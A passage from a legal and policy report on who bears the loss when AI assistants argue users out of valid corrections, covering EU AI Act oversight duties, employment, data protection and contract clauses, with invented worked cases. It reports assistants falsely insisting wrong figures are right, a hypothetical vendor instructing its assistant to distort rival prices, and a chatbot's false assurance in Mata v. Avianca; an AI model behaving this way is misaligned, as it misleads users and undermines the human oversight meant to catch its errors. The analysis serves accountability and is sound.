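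The UK's regime is narrower still. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the regime typically covers AI only when it is built into a tangible product, which excludes most standalone services, though the Law Commission is reviewing the rules. The EU planned a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but abandoned it. A European company that has lost money through an assistant must therefore rely mostly on its contract.

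### Can companies look after themselves?

The traditional justification for this is that companies, unlike consumers, can protect themselves. Only the manufacturer, not the vendor, knows that it places orders worth €460,000. The manufacturer can have a second employee read the quotations, insure against mistakes or negotiate a higher cap. A vendor that collects €14,400 a year can't sensibly guarantee every purchase its customers make. If the law forced it to, it would raise prices for everyone, including firms that check their orders properly.

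Much of the argument that business customers can protect themselves by contract is right, but it applies best to large buyers, whose procurement lawyers can ask for test results and get the terms changed. A company with 120 employees usually has to accept the standard terms. The report covers model clauses later, with the other remedies.

act legal's *Belgium B2B Unfair Terms* describes a "fear factor" as one reason for the Belgian rules, meaning that weaker businesses hesitate to challenge terms that a stronger partner imposes. That is probably less important here than in, say, a small supplier's dealings with a supermarket chain, since a software vendor has little reason to punish one customer for complaining. Ignorance matters more. A buyer can protect itself against a risk that it knows about, and everybody knows that assistants make mistakes. Hardly any buyer knows how often a particular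 assistant talks people out of valid corrections, because vendors don't publish the figure and a short trial won't reveal it.

The usual precaution also depends on the employee. A firm that asks a competent person to check the output has done what the contract requires and what most advisers would recommend. If the assistant can argue that person out of corrections, the firm still faces a risk it thought it had dealt with, and only the vendor is well placed to measure it.

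That is a reason to treat two kinds of clause differently. A cap on liability for ordinary errors is defensible even in standard terms, because the buyer can see the risk and reduce it. A clause that also protects a vendor which knew its assistant resisted valid corrections, and did not disclose it, is much harder to defend. German and Belgian law can already make roughly this distinction through gross fault. English law could do so through the reasonableness test and misrepresentation, though a court would judge the clause by what the parties knew, or should have known, when they signed.

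## When the person argued down is an employee

The analyst had no say in the contract between the manufacturer and the vendor. Somebody else chose the assistant, accepted the cap on liability and told her to use it, and she can't switch to a better one. If the firm expects ten supplier comparisons a day, she doesn't have time to argue with the assistant. But her name is on the recommendation when supplier B's invoices arrive.

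The harm to her is separate from the firm's €50,000 loss. She may get a warning or lose her job, and the work may become stressful if she has to argue with the assistant every day. Her checks are the firm's main safeguard, and she may also gradually lose the professional judgement they depend on.

Most of the laws that might help deal with one of these harms and ignore the other.

| Law | The firm's €50,000 | The analyst's own harm |
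|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Doubtful, because a company lost it | Only if significant, such as losing her job |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Not covered | Covered only if the system is for decisions about workers |
| Health and safety law | Not covered | Stress, and perhaps loss of judgement |
| Consultation and works-council law | Not covered | A say before the tool arrives, but no compensation |
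| Data protection law | Not covered | Automated decisions about her, and access to the chat log |
| Platform Work Directive | Not covered | Pressure, if she works through a platform |
| Dismissal and liability law | Limits what the firm can recover from her | Discipline and dismissal |

### The workplace in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. The preamble gives the imbalance of power between employers and workers as one reason for the ban.

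The legislature didn't make the same allowance for employees when it banned manipulation. Under Article 5(1)(a), an employee has to show the same significant harm as anyone else. Her dependence on her employer may affect how an authority weighs that harm, but it doesn't lower the threshold.

The emotion ban will rarely apply to an assistant that argues, because it covers only emotions inferred from biometric data. Under the Commission's guidelines, how a person types can count as biometric data, but what she types does not. An assistant that detects irritation in the analyst's voice and switches to a soothing tone is probably illegal at work. The same reply would fall outside the ban if the assistant inferred her irritation from her words.

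### When an assistant is a high-risk system

The Act's most useful duties here, on human oversight and on how employers use AI, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the areas in which stand-alone systems are high-risk, and its fourth point covers employment. That point includes systems intended for recruitment, decisions on the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating their performance.

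A general office assistant usually falls outside this category because classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, as described in its instructions and advertising. The analyst's assistant ranked two suppliers. Its answer caused an employee a good deal of trouble, but it wasn't a decision about an employee.

The same software can be high-risk under the Act if the vendor sells it for appraisals. In May 2026 the Commission opened a consultation, running until 23 June, on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems (McCann FitzGerald, *Employment Spotlight*). A final version may since have replaced them. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final one. Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect the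 classification because it doesn't change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only improve work that a person has already finished. An assistant that corrects the grammar in a manager's appraisal could qualify, unless it also profiles the employee.

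The awkward case is a manager who uses the ordinary office assistant to rank her five analysts, though the vendor never offered it for that. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer could therefore acquire obligations meant for software companies because of one manager's question. It is debatable whether a single question changes a system's purpose, but a standing practice of ranking staff this way probably does.

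None of these duties applies yet. The July amendments postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III systems, including those for employment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

### Whether an assistant that argues with its overseer meets Article 14

Suppose an insurer uses a high-risk assistant to rate its claims handlers. One handler closed 240 claims last year, and she was on parental leave for 12 weeks. The assistant divides 240 by 52 weeks, gets 4.6 a week and rates her below the team's average of 5.5. Her manager points out the leave. Over the 40 weeks she worked, the figure is 6.0, which is above average. The assistant apologises and produces a fuller table, but the table still divides by 52. The assistant says the rating is sound, and the manager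 signs it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

The vendor can easily answer that the manager could have typed 6.0 into the form and pressed a button, and that the screen carried a warning about automation bias. It can add that Article 14 requires the provider to enable oversight, and that nobody can guarantee every overseer will exercise it well.

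That reading makes the word "effectively" close to meaningless. The warning also addresses a different failure, automation bias, which usually means accepting an output without looking hard enough. This manager did look, found the mistake and then dropped her correction because of what the assistant told her. A system that lets her detect an anomaly and then persuades her there wasn't one has undone the ability that Article 14 requires.

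A serious counterargument is that a rule making high-risk systems yield to whoever oversees them would be worse for workers than no rule at all. Some overseers are wrong or unfair. If a manager who dislikes the handler wants to mark her down, an assistant that holds to the 6.0 protects her.

Article 14 is therefore better read as permitting resistance that depends on the data. A single failure like the one over the leave probably doesn't breach it, though it may raise a separate accuracy question. It would be hard to defend a provider whose system resists right and wrong corrections at nearly the same rate, as model B did in the earlier example.

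Even on this reading, Article 14 does little for the manager who gave in. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which here means protecting the handler from an unfair rating, with the manager as the safeguard. If the insurer later blames her for signing, Article 14 gives her no claim for having had a bad tool.

Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives. The authority requirement is important here because a manager who needs a director's approval for every override, but can accept a rating with one click, has much less authority than her job title suggests.

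### The duty to teach people about AI

Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, also covers ordinary office assistants. It requires providers and deployers to take measures on AI literacy, which roughly means knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly. Since the July 2026 amendments, companies must still support their employees' AI literacy but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

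A useful hour of training on this problem would teach employees that an apology doesn't mean the assistant has reread the document, that a new table may repeat the old error, and that after a second objection they should stop arguing and open the source. Most general courses warn that AI makes mistakes, but the analyst already knew that.

The duty gives her no right to compensation. It can still help her in a disciplinary hearing, because an employer that never taught its staff how the assistant responds to corrections has a weak case for calling her careless.

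### Stress and safety law

EU workplace safety law applies whether or not a system is high-risk, or even AI. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety requires employers to protect workers in every aspect related to their work. They must assess risks, including those from the choice of equipment, and consult workers on how new technology will affect their health and safety. A 1990 directive on work with display screens requires employers to analyse workstations for "problems of mental stress" and to use software that suits the task. Lawyers seldom mention the software rule in connection with AI, though they probably should.

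Disputes with an assistant become a health risk when they recur and the employee has targets to meet. A single dispute, such as the three rounds of tables about machined parts, isn't a hazard. Suppose a claims handler disputes six of the assistant's answers a day and each dispute takes ten minutes, or five hours a week in total. If her employer raised her target because AI was supposed to save time, she has to make up those hours or let errors through. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes how employers may expect more output because of AI while workers spend considerable time checking unreliable results.

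The evidence on health concerns software that manages workers rather than assistants they consult. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from the Finnish unions' Brussels office, cites a Eurofound survey in which 19% of EU workers said that software monitors their performance and 18% that it allocates their tasks. Workers under such systems reported more time pressure and stress, and monitoring had the strongest link with poor health. These are correlations, and employers may well introduce monitoring in jobs that were already stressful. An assistant may cause less strain than these systems, or more if a worker has to win an argument with it before she can finish.

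Safety law is better at preventing harm than at compensating people for it. A labour inspector can require an employer to include disputes with the assistant in its risk assessment before anyone falls ill, but an employee who wants compensation will usually need a diagnosed illness and proof that work caused it. Loss of professional judgement is the hardest harm to bring under safety law because it isn't an illness. A careful risk assessment could still treat it as a safety matter in jobs like nursing or aircraft maintenance, where a worker's doubts help protect other people.

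### What works councils and unions can demand

Workers can influence the tool before it is introduced. The EU's 2002 directive on information and consultation covers decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how a company organises work. Member states may apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to sites with at least 20, so the manufacturer, with 120, is probably large enough. An optional chat assistant may not be a substantial change, but making it the first step in every purchase is closer to one.

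German works councils have stronger rights. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act effectively lets them veto technical devices meant to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply it to any device capable of such monitoring, and a company assistant that stores each employee's prompts can do that.

In 2024, a works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court refused, largely because the employer couldn't see what they typed. A works council's right to negotiate over an assistant (co-determination) therefore depends on the employer having access to records of its use. An employee would need the same records to prove that the assistant argued her down.

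In February 2025 a French court in Nanterre suspended an employer's AI tools because the employer had started using them before its works council had finished the consultation. The employer called this a pilot phase, but the court considered that the pilot already put the tools into use. The ruling matters for AI assistants because companies tend to introduce them through pilots.

Consultation doesn't determine what the employer must agree to. A works council that has never heard of this problem will ask about surveillance and job losses, and the employer will introduce an assistant that still defends wrong answers.

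### Trust and confidence in the United Kingdom

UK employment contracts contain an implied term that the employer will not, without reasonable and proper cause, behave in a way likely to destroy or seriously damage the trust between it and the employee. The House of Lords confirmed this term in *Malik v BCCI* (1997), in which former employees of a bank claimed that its corrupt business had damaged their job prospects.

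The assistant's replies won't breach the term, because they are the product's output, and a spreadsheet tool that resists correction doesn't by itself destroy an employee's trust in her employer. The employer's own conduct might breach it. Suppose the analyst reports twice that the assistant defends wrong prices, her manager tells her to keep using it and stop complaining, and after the order the firm gives her a final warning for trusting it. She could argue that no reasonable employer would require her to rely on a tool, ignore her warnings about it and then punish her for relying on it.

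If she won that argument, she could resign and claim constructive dismissal. This is risky because she has to give up her job before she knows whether a tribunal agrees. She also normally needs two years' service, which is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027.

### Automated decisions and the chat log

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It doesn't fit the conversation about the parts, because the decision was about which supplier to use and a human made it.

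The article becomes relevant if the firm feeds the log into software that scores employees, then dismisses the analyst based on the score. It might still apply if a manager signs the dismissal. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), a credit agency calculated a score and a bank decided on the loan. The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A manager who always signs what the software recommends is much like that bank. If software also talks the manager out of her doubts before she signs, the argument for treating the score as the decision is stronger.

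Article 15, which entitles people to a copy of their personal data, is more useful for most employees. The Court held in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an employee's corrections in a chat probably are too. The analyst could ask for the log even if her employer did not want to release it, although the firm could black out trade secrets such as suppliers' terms.

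One of the Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR would narrow that right by letting companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Those purposes might include gathering evidence for an employment dispute. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the proposed amendments weaken the data rights of all workers. The amendments were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An employee who thinks she may need a log has reason to request it soon.

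### "Undue pressure" on platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses pressure from software on people who get their work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms must assess the psychosocial risks of their automated systems, and may not use those systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or otherwise endangers their health.

Suppose a courier tells a delivery app's assistant that the app has paid her for 12 deliveries when she made 14. At €5 per delivery, she is €10 short. The assistant sends her the same list three times and assures her that the total is right. If the assistant helps determine her pay, it is probably one of the automated systems the directive covers, and she has a right to have a human review significant decisions.

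Whether this is undue pressure is less certain, because the directive doesn't define the term. Unlike undue influence in consumer law, undue pressure doesn't require a position of power or a changed decision. But the words "or otherwise" suggest that the pressure must be of a kind that threatens health. One dispute over €10 wouldn't meet that test, while an assistant that argues every week with someone who can't reach a human and whose rent depends on the answer might.

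Article 10 of the EU Platform Work Directive requires platforms to assign people to oversee their automated systems and to give them authority to override those systems. It also protects these overseers from dismissal and discipline for doing that job. The AI Act requires overseers to have authority but gives them no such protection.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, based on Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. In the other member states, a courier generally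 can't enforce the directive against a private platform until her country implements it, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

The Platform Work Directive doesn't help the analyst, because she isn't a platform worker. Its rules would cover ordinary employees only if a member state chose to extend them, and Germany had no plan to do so in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive* (2026).

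### Whether the firm can punish her for giving in

The firm might want the €50,000 back from her, but in much of Europe it has little chance of recovering it. German courts make employees pay nothing for slight negligence and a share of the loss for ordinary negligence. Employees usually owe the full amount only for gross negligence or intent. Belgian employees are liable for fraud, gross fault or habitual minor fault, and French employees are generally liable only if they meant to harm the employer. English law is harsher in principle. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver who had injured a colleague had to reimburse his employer. Such claims are rare, partly because few employees have the money to pay.

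A warning or dismissal is the more realistic threat. A UK tribunal asks whether the employer acted reasonably. In a misconduct case, under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the employer must have genuinely believed the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. Giving in to an assistant looks more like a lapse in performance than misconduct, and an employer would usually be expected to offer training or a warning before dismissing someone for a first lapse.

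Both sides can use the log. It shows that she checked the quotation and objected three times, which is more than many colleagues would have done, but also that she had the right price in front of her and recommended B anyway. A fair investigator would read the assistant's replies as well as her messages, and ask whether the firm required her to use the tool, how long she had for each comparison, what training she had, and whether a second person should have reviewed a €460,000 order.

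The best-known rulings on relying on AI concern lawyers, who owe courts duties that an analyst doesn't owe anyone, but the facts of *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) are still very close. A New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched and wrote a court submission citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. It apologised for the earlier confusion, said it had double-checked and found the case, and told him he could look it up in the main legal databases. Schwartz hadn't corrected ChatGPT, since he didn't know the case was fake, but he had doubted it, and the false assurance helped remove his doubt.

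The judge fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he faulted the lawyers mainly for standing by the cases after their opponent and the court had questioned them. The decision therefore gives an employer some support for saying that an assistant's assurance doesn't excuse a professional from opening the source. It gives much less support for punishing someone who was open about what had happened. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned in *Ayinde*, which covered two similar cases, that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures to prevent misuse of AI. By that logic, a disciplinary panel should look at the managers' conduct too.

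An employer that assumes its software is right will misjudge the employee who disputes it as well as the one who gives in. The Post Office scandal illustrates the first mistake. The British Post Office held the people who ran its branches responsible for shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting system, although many of them insisted that the figures were wrong. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause such shortfalls. The parallel is inexact, because most of the claimants were contractors and nobody had talked them out of their objections.

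In the United States, most private-sector employees work "at will", so the employer can dismiss them for following the assistant or for ignoring it. A union contract often requires just cause for dismissal, which raises questions much like those a UK tribunal asks. Federal labour law also protects most employees who complain together about working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two analysts who report together that the assistant defends wrong prices are therefore safer than one who reports it alone.

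How an employer assigns blame also affects how often employees give in to assistants. Suppose the analyst expects three times as much blame for overriding the assistant wrongly as for following it wrongly. If the chance that she is right is *p*, her expected blame is 3 × (1 − *p*) if she overrides it and *p* if she gives in. Overriding is safer for her only if *p* is above 75%, whereas with equal blame the threshold would be 50%. The firm should want an analyst who is 70% sure of a figure to insist on it, but she has good reason to keep quiet. If a firm punishes both mistakes heavily, employees will probably avoid using the assistant or avoid leaving a record of using it.

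### New rules, and who wants them

The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would deal with algorithmic management, meaning software that allocates, monitors or evaluates work. The European Parliament asked for legislation on the subject in December 2025. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* lists algorithmic management as one of five priority areas in a consultation that ran until 28 September 2026, and says the Commission hadn't decided whether to propose one directive or several. The proposal was due by the end of the year. It was still unpublished on 1 December, when EFBWW, the European construction workers' federation, rallied outside the Commission.

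Unions want binding law. ETUC's *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* calls for directives that regulate workplace AI on a "human-in-control" principle and prevent psychosocial risks. Finunions reports that UNI Europa, the service workers' federation, wants workers to be informed and have a say before a system is introduced. Aloisi and De Stefano go further and argue for collective bargaining over design, with employers responsible for the software they buy and vendors accountable for its flaws. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consultation with workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms is a small sample, but the result is evidence against the idea that consultation must slow things down.

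Employers doubt that new law is necessary. Writing for the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand*, Lilliehöök wants the Commission to demonstrate a gap in the law first, and points out that employers already have to assess psychosocial risks. She has a point about stress, since an inspector could ask about disputes with an assistant under the 1989 directive. But that directive doesn't protect an employee whom the firm punishes for trusting a tool it told her to use, and it doesn't cover whether the tool yields to valid corrections.

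The unions' demands may not cover that either. On paper, "human in control" describes the analyst's situation quite well, since she made the recommendation and could have rejected the assistant's table. The debate is also about software that manages workers, and a law defined in those terms could leave out software that workers only consult.

American state laws have the same focus. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has required them to tell employees when they use it for such decisions. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about workers, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. In October 2025 the state's governor vetoed a broader bill, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline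 or dismiss people. Under the bill, the manufacturer would have needed a person to decide on the analyst's warning, but that person could still have asked the assistant whether the warning was justified.

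## Deciding real cases and closing the gaps

Changing one fact in the manufacturer's case can trigger a law that did not apply before. In each of the four invented cases below, the user is right, the assistant apologises but keeps its answer, and the user gives in.

### Four cases, each with one fact changed

A freelance illustrator pays €20 a month for an AI assistant that she uses for client work. When she asks it to cancel her plan, it replies that she has signed up for a full year. She points out that the terms let her leave at the end of any month, but it says it has checked her contract, so she pays for seven more months, or €140. Unlike the analyst's decision, hers concerned the vendor's own product, and the vendor kept the money. If she had used the plan mostly in private life, consumer law would very probably treat the false statement as misleading. Because she bought it for work,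 she has to rely on the contract, which still lets her leave, or on a national rule such as Italy's protection for microenterprises. She might do better in the United States, where the FTC has often treated small firms as consumers.

In the second case, a software company that also sells data storage has instructed its assistant to defend the company's products whenever a user finds a cheaper rival. A customer's analyst compares the company's storage, at €90,000 a year, with a rival's at €72,000. The assistant adds a €25,000 moving charge to the rival's price, although the rival's quotation waives that charge. The analyst points to the waiver but then gives in, and her firm pays €18,000 too much for the year. The instruction largely settles the argument over "purposefully" in the AI Act's ban, but the loss still falls on a company. Misrepresentation is the better claim because the false comparison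 led the firm into a contract with the vendor itself. The reply also promoted the vendor's goods, so the EU's advertising directive applies. It requires comparisons with competitors to be objective and not misleading, so the rival also has grounds to object.

A hospital pharmacist checks a prescription for a child who weighs 20 kg. The protocol allows 15 mg per kilogram a day in three doses, or 300 mg a day in doses of 100 mg. The assistant mistakes the daily 15 mg per kilogram for the amount per dose and recommends 300 mg three times a day. The pharmacist objects but gives in and releases three times the right amount, and the child suffers kidney damage. This serious physical harm meets the AI Act's harm requirement. The Commission's allowance for hallucination is also weaker in health care. The family's most direct claim is against the hospital for negligence. If the assistant reached the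 market after 9 December 2026, the family could also use the new product liability rules.

A recruiter's AI assistant misses an applicant's certificate worth 10 points and scores her 64, below the 70 she needs. When the recruiter points out the certificate, the assistant gives a longer breakdown that still totals 64, and the recruiter rejects her. The assistant influenced the recruiter, but the applicant lost the chance of a job. The AI Act's high-risk duties fit this case well but don't apply until December 2027. Until then, data protection law is the better route, because it requires personal data to be accurate and restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

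| Case | Law most likely to apply | Weakest element | Missing fact | Who could complain, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (running case) | Contract and misrepresentation, over the vendor's sales claims | The link between those claims and the €50,000 | Whether the vendor had tested how the assistant handles right corrections | The manufacturer, to a court; anyone, to the national AI authority |
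| Freelancer | Contract law, or consumer law if her use is mostly private | Her status as a consumer | What she mainly uses the plan for | The freelancer, to a court, or to the consumer authority if she is a consumer |
| Vendor's own products | Misrepresentation and the rules on comparative advertising | Reliance, because the analyst had read the waiver | The vendor's exact instructions and who wrote them | The buyer or the rival, to a court; anyone, to the AI authority |
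| Pharmacist | Negligence and product liability | Causation, because the pharmacist knew the right dose | What the vendor said the assistant was for | The family, to a court; the family or the hospital, to the AI or medical-device authority |
| Recruiter | Data protection law now, high-risk duties later | Whether the rejection was an automated decision | How often recruiters overrule the score | The applicant, to the data protection authority |

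The table leaves out a practical problem, which is that the applicant doesn't know the assistant missed her certificate. She will find out only if she asks the company for her data.

### Which authority handles an AI Act complaint

Since July 2026, which authority handles a complaint has depended partly on who built the model. Under the amended Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the provider if the same company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the assistant. The manufacturer's vendor runs its assistant on another company's model, so a complaint about the vendor goes to the national authority. So does a complaint about how an employer uses an assistant, unless the employer belongs to the group that made the assistant.

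CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* summarises the exceptions, one of which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation. Software that its maker intends for calculating doses is usually a medical device, so the pharmacist's case would probably stay with national authorities if the hospital had bought such a product. If the hospital used a general office assistant from a large AI company, the AI Office would oversee the provider.

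A complaint to the wrong authority may still succeed, because a national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. It can order a company to keep data and documents, but a complainant should save her own copy of the conversation first, because the vendor may keep its logs for less than four months.

### Why the maximum fine predicts little

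The AI Act's maximum fine for a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion is €140 million (7% of turnover), which is 2,800 times what the manufacturer lost.

An authority has to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether the company acted deliberately and what it did to limit the harm. These factors would count little against a vendor that misread one price and corrected the fault within a week, but more against one that had instructed its assistant to defend its own storage.

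Enforcement has also barely begun. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first checks for prohibited AI practices, which included telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). At EU level, Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began in August (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The unit is unlikely to give high priority to a wrong comparison of machined parts.

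A vendor will consider the likely fine rather than the maximum. Suppose, using invented percentages, that it sees a 1 in 200 chance of a fine and expects that fine to be 2% of the maximum, or €2.8 million. Its expected cost is €14,000, which would pay for perhaps two months of an engineer's time. The incentive can therefore be weak even when the maximum is very large. For now, customers who ask about the fault before they sign may influence vendors more than the fine does.

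### What employers can do

Walsh reports that Randazzo and his colleagues, who studied the consultants, advised employers to have facts checked outside the chat, train people to recognise persuasion, ask the assistant for neutral replies, and run separate "judge agents" that criticise its output. The study tested none of these measures, but other researchers have tested some similar ones.

Checking outside the chat has the best support, provided that people see the source and not another opinion about it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and varied how much of a fact-checking model's work they saw. The comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checking model was least confident. When its verdict was right, workers who saw only its search results and quotations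 were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided workers, but workers who also saw its reasoning and verdict did significantly worse.

This suggests showing the analyst the line with the €46 without the assistant's view of it. But the benefit may not last. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate overall. Nobody in these experiments argued with a worker who had already found the mistake, so this approach may work less well in an office.

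Splitting the task also seems to help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's answers to difficult questions adopted wrong ones more often than not. People who worked on smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answers, didn't show the same over-reliance. The manufacturer could have the analyst type each unit price from the quotation and let a spreadsheet formula multiply it by 10,000. The hospital could likewise use an ordinary dose calculator.

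The case for prompts that tell people to think first is less convincing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts for people writing with AI. Most differences in over-reliance between the prompts were not statistically significant, and combining two of them may have made people slightly worse at judging whether the AI's work contained errors.

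Employees also should not ask "are you sure?" after every answer. *Room to Reconsider* gives a formula for how a challenge without reasons changes accuracy. If a model's first answers are right with frequency *a*, and it repairs a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. One small model was right 66% of the time, repaired 43.2% of its errors and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers, so the challenge raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. At the same rates, an assistant that was right 95% of the time would lose about 11 points. The model abandoned fewer right answers on an easier test, but an assistant that was right 95% of the time would still lose about one point at those rates. It is better to object only when a mistake is suspected and to give the reason, such as the line in the quotation.

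A second system that criticises the first is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, compared the errors of seven models and found an average correlation of 0.285. By their formula, *N* models with an average correlation ρ are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. That makes the seven models equivalent to about 2.6, and an assistant with one critic would be equivalent to about 1.6 at the same correlation. A simple vote among the seven got 88.6% of the questions right, while the best single model got 95.3%. Weighting each model by its past reliability raised the group to 96.2%, so an employer needs to know which system is better at which task before combining their answers by vote.

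People can also trust the critic too much. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements with an AI judge's findings on the screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product, although only 46% of those findings matched labels from people who could not see the judge's output. But they rejected 153 of its 187 findings about pronunciation, perhaps because anyone can hear how a word sounds. A critic is therefore probably most useful when it points to something the employee can check for herself. Two AI systems arguing opposite sides may achieve little, since Jain and colleagues found that such a debate neither helped nor misled their workers.

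Access to the logs determines who can prove what happened, though logs don't prevent mistakes. The employer should keep them long enough to cover a dispute, and agree with its works council that managers will not use them to rank staff. An employee who is losing an argument with an assistant can write the figure she believes is right on the order form, or email it to a colleague, before she reads another reply. This gives her a record outside the vendor's control and lets someone else check the quotation.

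### What buyers can put in the contract

A buyer might ask the vendor to promise that the assistant will accept corrections when the user is right. Four of the ten models that Nee and colleagues examined show that this promise is dangerous on its own.

| Model | Accepts right corrections | Gives in to wrong ones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 8.3% | 71.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 47.6% | 52.2 points |
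| GPT-4o-mini | 31.6% | 3.9% | 27.7 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

SmolLM3-3B would satisfy any clause about accepting right corrections, because it accepts whatever the user suggests, and GPT-4o-mini would satisfy any clause about resisting wrong ones. A contract for any model therefore needs to include both how often it accepts right corrections and how often it resists wrong ones. The figures for these models don't describe the office assistants of late 2026, because the models are old or small and answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter.

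A reasonable clause might require the assistant to accept at least 90% of right corrections and no more than 10% of wrong ones, using documents like the buyer's own. With about 140 corrections of each kind, chance would shift a 90% result by roughly five points either way. Three details affect whether the test means anything:

- The vendor should run it at the product's normal settings. In *Room to Reconsider*, the same model repaired 12.3% of its errors when it had to keep its reply very short and 43.2% when it had about ten times as much room.
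- The test should last several rounds. According to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), some newer leading models resisted challenges that had moved earlier versions but remained vulnerable to later challenges in the same conversation.
- Each reply should state whether the answer has changed and quote the line it relies on. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models which do correct a user's false statement often mix the correction with agreement, so the user may miss it.

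The buyer also needs access to the full logs, and the vendor should keep the same model version available for a fixed period after a dispute, perhaps 90 days.

The clause on liability for known faults is the most valuable and the hardest to draft. The buyer wants the cap on damages lifted if the vendor knew, and did not disclose, that the assistant resisted valid corrections. But a clause that penalises only knowledge gives the vendor a reason not to test. The contract should require the vendor to repeat the test before each change of model and disclose the results, and should treat a vendor that skips the test as if it had known of the fault.

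Vendors can fairly object that unlimited liability would be out of proportion to €14,400 a year in fees, and that a buyer's own instructions can change how an assistant responds. A higher cap, say €250,000, and an exception for faults the buyer caused would largely answer these objections. It is unclear whether such clauses reduce losses in practice. A vendor could tune its product to the agreed questions, so the buyer should keep some questions secret.

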